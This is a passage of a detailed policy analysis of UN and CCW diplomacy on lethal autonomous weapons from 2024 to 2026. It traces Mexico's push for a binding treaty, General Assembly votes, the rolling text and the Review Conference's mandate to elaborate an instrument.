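The Assembly added international criminal law to the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons. It also reaffirmed that armies must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. The Assembly also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. It had not mentioned those calls in 2023, but noting them did not commit it to act on them.

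The main practical result was two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025. They were open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. According to the mandate quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, participants were to consider Guterres's report "in full complementarity with" the Group of Governmental Experts, including matters the Group might not yet have discussed in detail.

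The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and Mexico voted in favour. A comparison of the two Assembly votes, based on the UN General Assembly's roll call for 2024, gives these changes:

| December 2023 | December 2024 | States |
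|---|---|---|
| Against | In favour | Mali |
| Against | Abstained | India |
| Abstained | Against | North Korea |
| Abstained | In favour | Madagascar, Niger, United Arab Emirates |
| Abstained | Did not vote | South Sudan |
| In favour or did not vote | Abstained | Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Ukraine |

Fiji had sponsored the 2023 resolution, and Poland had welcomed its link to the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many abstaining states had invested heavily in military artificial intelligence, but did not explain why particular states had changed position.

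The organisation also saw "wide and growing state support" in the result. The support was wide, but the evidence that it grew is weak. Yes votes in the Assembly rose from 152 to 166, while the number of members not voting fell from 26 to 9. In the First Committee, yes votes fell from 164 to 161.

Russia and Israel requested votes on the draft, and the Committee voted separately on 19 paragraphs. The paragraph on holding the consultations in New York received the fewest yes votes, and the Assembly approved it by 134 to 3, with 21 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. States were more hesitant about a second venue than about the resolution as a whole.

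### Objections from both sides

Supporters of a treaty thought the step was too small. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) called it "extremely disappointing" that the sponsors had not proposed urgent treaty negotiations. The campaign blamed a few highly militarised states for demanding cuts to the text. In *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, Acheson (2024) accused most nuclear-armed states of weakening the consultations. Human Rights Watch named the United States as the most notable opponent of a negotiating mandate.

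Alexander Kmentt, who had presented the 2023 draft for Austria, shared some of the disappointment. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that he regretted that the consultations would last only two days and that the text did not focus more explicitly on regulation. He still welcomed the New York venue because he wanted the subject higher on the political agenda. He thought the Geneva group had to move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible, and that the Assembly helped build momentum.

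The sponsors chose to compromise, although no state could have vetoed a stronger draft in the Assembly. Austria's delegate said they wanted to build on the previous year's text and reflect the breadth of views states had sent to Guterres. Stop Killer Robots also acknowledged that the main sponsors had taken care to support the Geneva group's mandate. A demand for negotiations in New York would probably have lost them the votes of the United States and Australia, and perhaps of some treaty supporters who preferred the CCW. As a result, Mexico and its partners obtained only a discussion of the treaty question, with no commitment to negotiate.

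Russia made the opposite complaint. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegate accused the sponsors of trying to launch "a parallel discussion track", saw no added value in the consultations and opposed artificial deadlines. Russia also denied that human rights law and the principles of humanity could by themselves justify restrictions on a weapon, whereas Mexico relied on both in arguing for a treaty.

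India moved from a no vote to an abstention but still objected to duplicated work. *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) records that India abstained on the paragraphs about the consultations. India also voted against a paragraph that referred to human rights and criminal law, which it considered outside the First Committee's remit.

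The consultations posed little danger to the Geneva talks because they were short and informal, and the sponsors had directed them towards questions the Group had not fully covered. Russia had more reason to worry about where they might lead, since Mexico had told Guterres that it wanted the Assembly to guide the issue and help bring about negotiations. But Resolution 79/62 did not start negotiations, which would need another decision by states.

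### Resolution 79/239 on military artificial intelligence

On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, a separate resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, whose drafting the Netherlands and South Korea had led. It covers military artificial intelligence broadly, which can include software for analysing intelligence or planning supplies, while Resolution 79/62 deals only with autonomous weapons, whether or not they use artificial intelligence.

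To follow up the new resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for another report on states' views, this time specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems. It encouraged states to address both the opportunities and the risks of the technology, and to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* describes these provisions as they appeared in the draft. The adopted text, published by the United Nations, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of artificial intelligence capabilities.

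The United Nations' record of the draft, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), lists 22 original sponsors and 43 later ones, but not Mexico. The sponsors included Britain, France, Turkey and the United States, none of which had sponsored Resolution 79/62. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also sponsored the text after abstaining on autonomous weapons.

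The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Mexico gave an explanation of vote and was not among the eight states that opposed or abstained, so it almost certainly voted yes. The Assembly voted 159 to 2 in favour, with 5 abstentions. In its later reply under the resolution, *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, Mexico accepted that military artificial intelligence could bring benefits but called for urgent, coordinated attention to its challenges.

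## The treaty question in New York and Geneva, 2025 and 2026

The consultations scheduled in Resolution 79/62 took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, counted at least 96 participating states and reported that most speakers supported a legally binding instrument. Speakers also raised human rights and the use of autonomous weapons by police and border forces, which widened the debate beyond humanitarian law, the main focus in Geneva.

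Mexico spoke in five sessions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The sessions covered Guterres's report and legal, security, technological and ethical questions. UNODA posted no Mexican text and Acheson quotes none, so what Mexico said is uncertain. Its statements were probably in line with its 2024 reply to Guterres and its speech to the UN Disarmament Commission on 7 April, in which Mexico (2025) said that narratives about the benefits of technology for warfare were contrary to the mandate of UN member states.

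States continued to disagree over forums. Australia spoke for 21 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which feared that a process outside the Group of Governmental Experts "would take us backwards rather than forwards". The statement, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025), described the Group as the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept. Acheson reports that Israel, Russia and the United States also objected to parallel work. Egypt replied that technology had far outpaced diplomacy and asked whether the Group's mandate was out of date. Brazil complained that some states acted as if they had a veto even over agendas.

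### Mexico's demands in 2025

In Resolution 79/239, the Assembly asked about military uses of artificial intelligence other than autonomous weapons. Mexico discussed autonomous weapons in its reply anyway, because it did not want states to split the subject between separate debates. It wrote that it had promoted and co-sponsored Resolutions 78/241 and 79/62 to consolidate a legitimate multilateral space for dealing with these weapons, and confirmed that it had taken part in the 2023 Costa Rica conference.

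Mexico again asked for negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and wanted effective mechanisms for implementation, monitoring and accountability. Its list of weapons to ban was shorter than in 2024, leaving out those that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Mexico was probably summarizing its position rather than retreating from it, since in the same reply it asked for rigorous testing and for meaningful human control throughout a system's life. It also warned that talk of "responsible" military artificial intelligence must not imply acceptance of autonomous capabilities while clear international rules are missing.

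Mexico repeated the demand for a treaty in the First Committee on 8 October 2025. In *Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu, Encargada de Negocios a.i*, its chargé d'affaires in New York, Buenrostro Massieu (2025), called for a legally binding instrument "without delay or preconditions". She welcomed the work of the Geneva group's Dutch chair, who in her view had already identified the elements needed to begin negotiations. She also proposed that the Committee urgently address the dangers of integrating artificial intelligence into nuclear command and control.

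On 23 October Mexico said that the Dutch chair's document contained "sufficient elements and a solid basis" for an instrument, and that the outcome had to be legally binding. The speech, *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025), also recalls that Mexico belonged to the core group behind the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Mexico deplored several states' recent decisions to leave those treaties. The withdrawals complicate Mexico's case for a binding instrument, because they show that a treaty binds a government only as long as it chooses to remain a party.

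### Whether better targeting justifies the weapons

In 2022 Chile and Mexico had barely addressed the claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Mexico answered it on 27 October 2025 in its *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre otras medidas de desarme*. Its delegate acknowledged the argument that such weapons would select military targets better and so, in theory, protect civilians, but replied that this reasoning supports more efficient militarisation instead of preventing conflict. Mexico wanted the money to go into artificial intelligence that would improve compliance with humanitarian law, help distribute aid or support UN peace operations.

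This does not answer the strongest version of the argument. Humanitarian law exists because prevention sometimes fails. Suppose an army already at war wants to destroy a radar vehicle parked in a town. It can shell the area or send the radar-hunting drone described earlier. If the drone reliably hits only the vehicle and the shells do not, a rule against the drone would lead to more deaths. The United States and Russia had both claimed such gains in accuracy, and the 2024 United Nations report covered the weapons' possible advantages as well as concerns about them.

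Mexico's position on benefits was also uneven. In its written reply, Mexico accepted that artificial intelligence might make operational decisions more efficient under certain conditions, provided that humans kept meaningful control. But three weeks after asking for a treaty without preconditions, it urged states to avoid any narrative of benefits for war. Software that stops a soldier from firing on a school bus would improve compliance with humanitarian law, as Mexico wanted, and would also make the army more effective.

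The accuracy argument has gaps, however. Outsiders can hardly test it unless armies disclose how often their weapons hit the wrong target in combat. Much of the gain in accuracy might also come from software that advises a human operator and leaves the decision to that person. Greater accuracy also does not address Mexico's older worry that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start. Under the two-part treaty that Mexico supports, a more accurate weapon could remain legal if people could understand and control it, so the argument counts mainly against a total ban.

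### Resolution 80/57

Mexico was again an original sponsor when the UN General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2025. Draft A/C.1/80/L.41, dated 14 October, names 21 sponsors. Fifteen of them had also tabled the 2024 draft, and the other six were Cuba, Kazakhstan, Moldova, San Marino, Tonga and Venezuela. Ten more states signed on later, bringing the total to 31, according to the General Assembly's library record of the draft.

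The library record of the adopted text has a different list of additional sponsors, including China, Russia and Mexico. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, because Russia had voted against both earlier resolutions and Mexico had no reason to sign on late to a draft it had tabled itself.

According to a summary by Stop Killer Robots, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In 2024 it had only noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, so this was a step towards what Mexico wanted. But the Assembly left the negotiations to the CCW.

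The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Votes against rose from 3 in 2024 to 6, and abstentions fell from 15 to 7.

The United States voted against the 2025 resolution, after voting in favour in 2023 and 2024. The text looked ahead to negotiations, which was hard to reconcile with the earlier US view that treaty talks were premature. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain the vote just as well. Losing US support mattered to the sponsors more than losing one vote out of 177 normally would, because the next step was in Geneva, where the United States could block it.

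### The rolling text and the paper of 44 states

The document Mexico had praised is known as the rolling text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, revised it from 2024 to 2026 in response to states' comments. The Group's task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The text was therefore a list of possible contents, and states had not agreed that the instrument would be a treaty.

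In its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), Brazil told the Group that 39 High Contracting Parties, including Mexico, and three observer states supported a joint position on the rolling text. By late November the alliance had grown to 42 parties and two observers, Kiribati and Thailand. In a working paper, these 44 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Any issues still open at the end of 2026 could be settled in those negotiations.

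The 44 states described the text as having the same two tiers as the Chile–Mexico draft of 2022. The wording on human control differed because they saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An army could use this phrase to argue that a gun defending a ship on the open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. It could also argue this under "meaningful human control", but the newer phrase makes the argument easier because it explicitly ties control to context.

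Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots both saw value in the text. Human Rights Watch praised its structure as "a valuable framework" in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (September 2026). In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots objected that states had not dealt with weapons that target people, which the campaign wants to ban. Mexico's own proposals contained no such ban, so the omission gave Mexico little reason to reject the text.

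The joint paper brought Mexico allies that its own treaty drafts had not attracted. France, which had firmly opposed a new treaty in 2020, signed the paper, as did eight other members of the group for which Australia had spoken in May: Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden. The wider support came with vaguer wording. The 44 states wrote of "an instrument" without saying that it must be legally binding, which Mexico had insisted on a month earlier.

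Within a few weeks, Mexico sponsored a resolution in New York and promised to negotiate in Geneva. The two moves are consistent if Mexico was using the Assembly to show how many states wanted a treaty and to pressure the CCW. In 2024 it had told Guterres that the Assembly should guide international work on autonomous weapons, but by late 2025 it was willing to negotiate in the CCW if its members agreed to.

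The November 2025 annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. They set dates for two more sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts and for the November 2026 Review Conference, a larger meeting that would decide the next steps.

### Proposals for a negotiating mandate in 2026

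By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. More than 70 states, 66 of them High Contracting Parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

On 5 September the CCW's 128 parties agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They left the decision on a treaty to the Review Conference. Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. His newsletter, which Lex International publishes, is openly critical of both governments, but it gives the most detailed account of these talks.

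Mexico made its clearest move of the year in October, when it joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing that the CCW negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. An expert group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven governments wanted negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, even though those were weaker than the earlier rolling text. Their proposal did not list any prohibitions.

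Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. His draft mandate also provided for a protocol, but allowed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028. He wrote it as the committee's future chair, so it is not necessarily the national position of Peru, which had signed the paper of the 44 states.

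Several European governments wanted a firm mandate. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, quotes Norway's call for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. But Britain, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states had not joined the 44-state paper.

The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. On 29 October 2026 they voted against the new First Committee draft, as did Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The draft passed with 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. It would have the Assembly call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons, a more direct request than in 2025. Løvold does not name the sponsors, but Mexico was probably one of them, since it had been a sponsor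 in each of the three previous years. The draft then went to the full Assembly, which had voted on its three predecessors in December.

### The mandate of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

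Schialer's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline like the one that Mexico and its partners had proposed. But under the consensus rule the majority had to keep giving way. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
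| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
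| Final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the final text. The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than it seems, because in 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-led resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The loss of "protocol" is more serious, because a protocol would be legally binding, while an "instrument" could be a protocol, a set of voluntary guidelines or a mixture of the two. States have two years to write it, and any party can block its contents or its legal form.

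The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that he expected the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That would preserve the two-part structure in practice, but the states did not write that structure into the mandate. Løvold concluded that governments serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

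The case for accepting the deal is that it keeps the United States and Russia, both big arms producers, in the talks, since a protocol they refused to join would not restrict their weapons. But neither government has given any sign of accepting binding rules, so two more years of work could produce only non-binding guidelines. Mexico could still call its proposal preventive in 2016, but armies are already using autonomous weapons, and Løvold cites reports that link them to civilian deaths in Ukraine.

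Mexico did not get the mandate it had proposed. As a High Contracting Party, it could have blocked the weaker text but let it pass. It lost nothing by doing so, because a failed conference would have left the CCW with no mandate, and Mexico can still argue for a protocol in the new talks.

### The Article 8 route

The Convention also allows treaty negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, any High Contracting Party, including Mexico, can propose an additional protocol. Stop Killer Robots explains that the party first sends a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all parties whether they want a conference. If a majority agrees, currently 65 of the 128 parties, he convenes one. All states could attend, including those outside the CCW.

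The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the rolling text would be just enough, but their declaration did not commit them to vote for this procedure. Some may want to give the new mandate its two years first, or may not want to open talks against the wishes of the United States. If two of them withheld their support and no other party replaced them, the proposal would fail.

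Article 8 might also only postpone the veto problem. It provides that a conference adopts additional protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend the conference and insist that no protocol pass without its agreement. To rule that out, supporters would need a separate treaty outside the CCW, like the ones on landmines and cluster munitions that Mexico helped bring about, or a General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations by majority vote.
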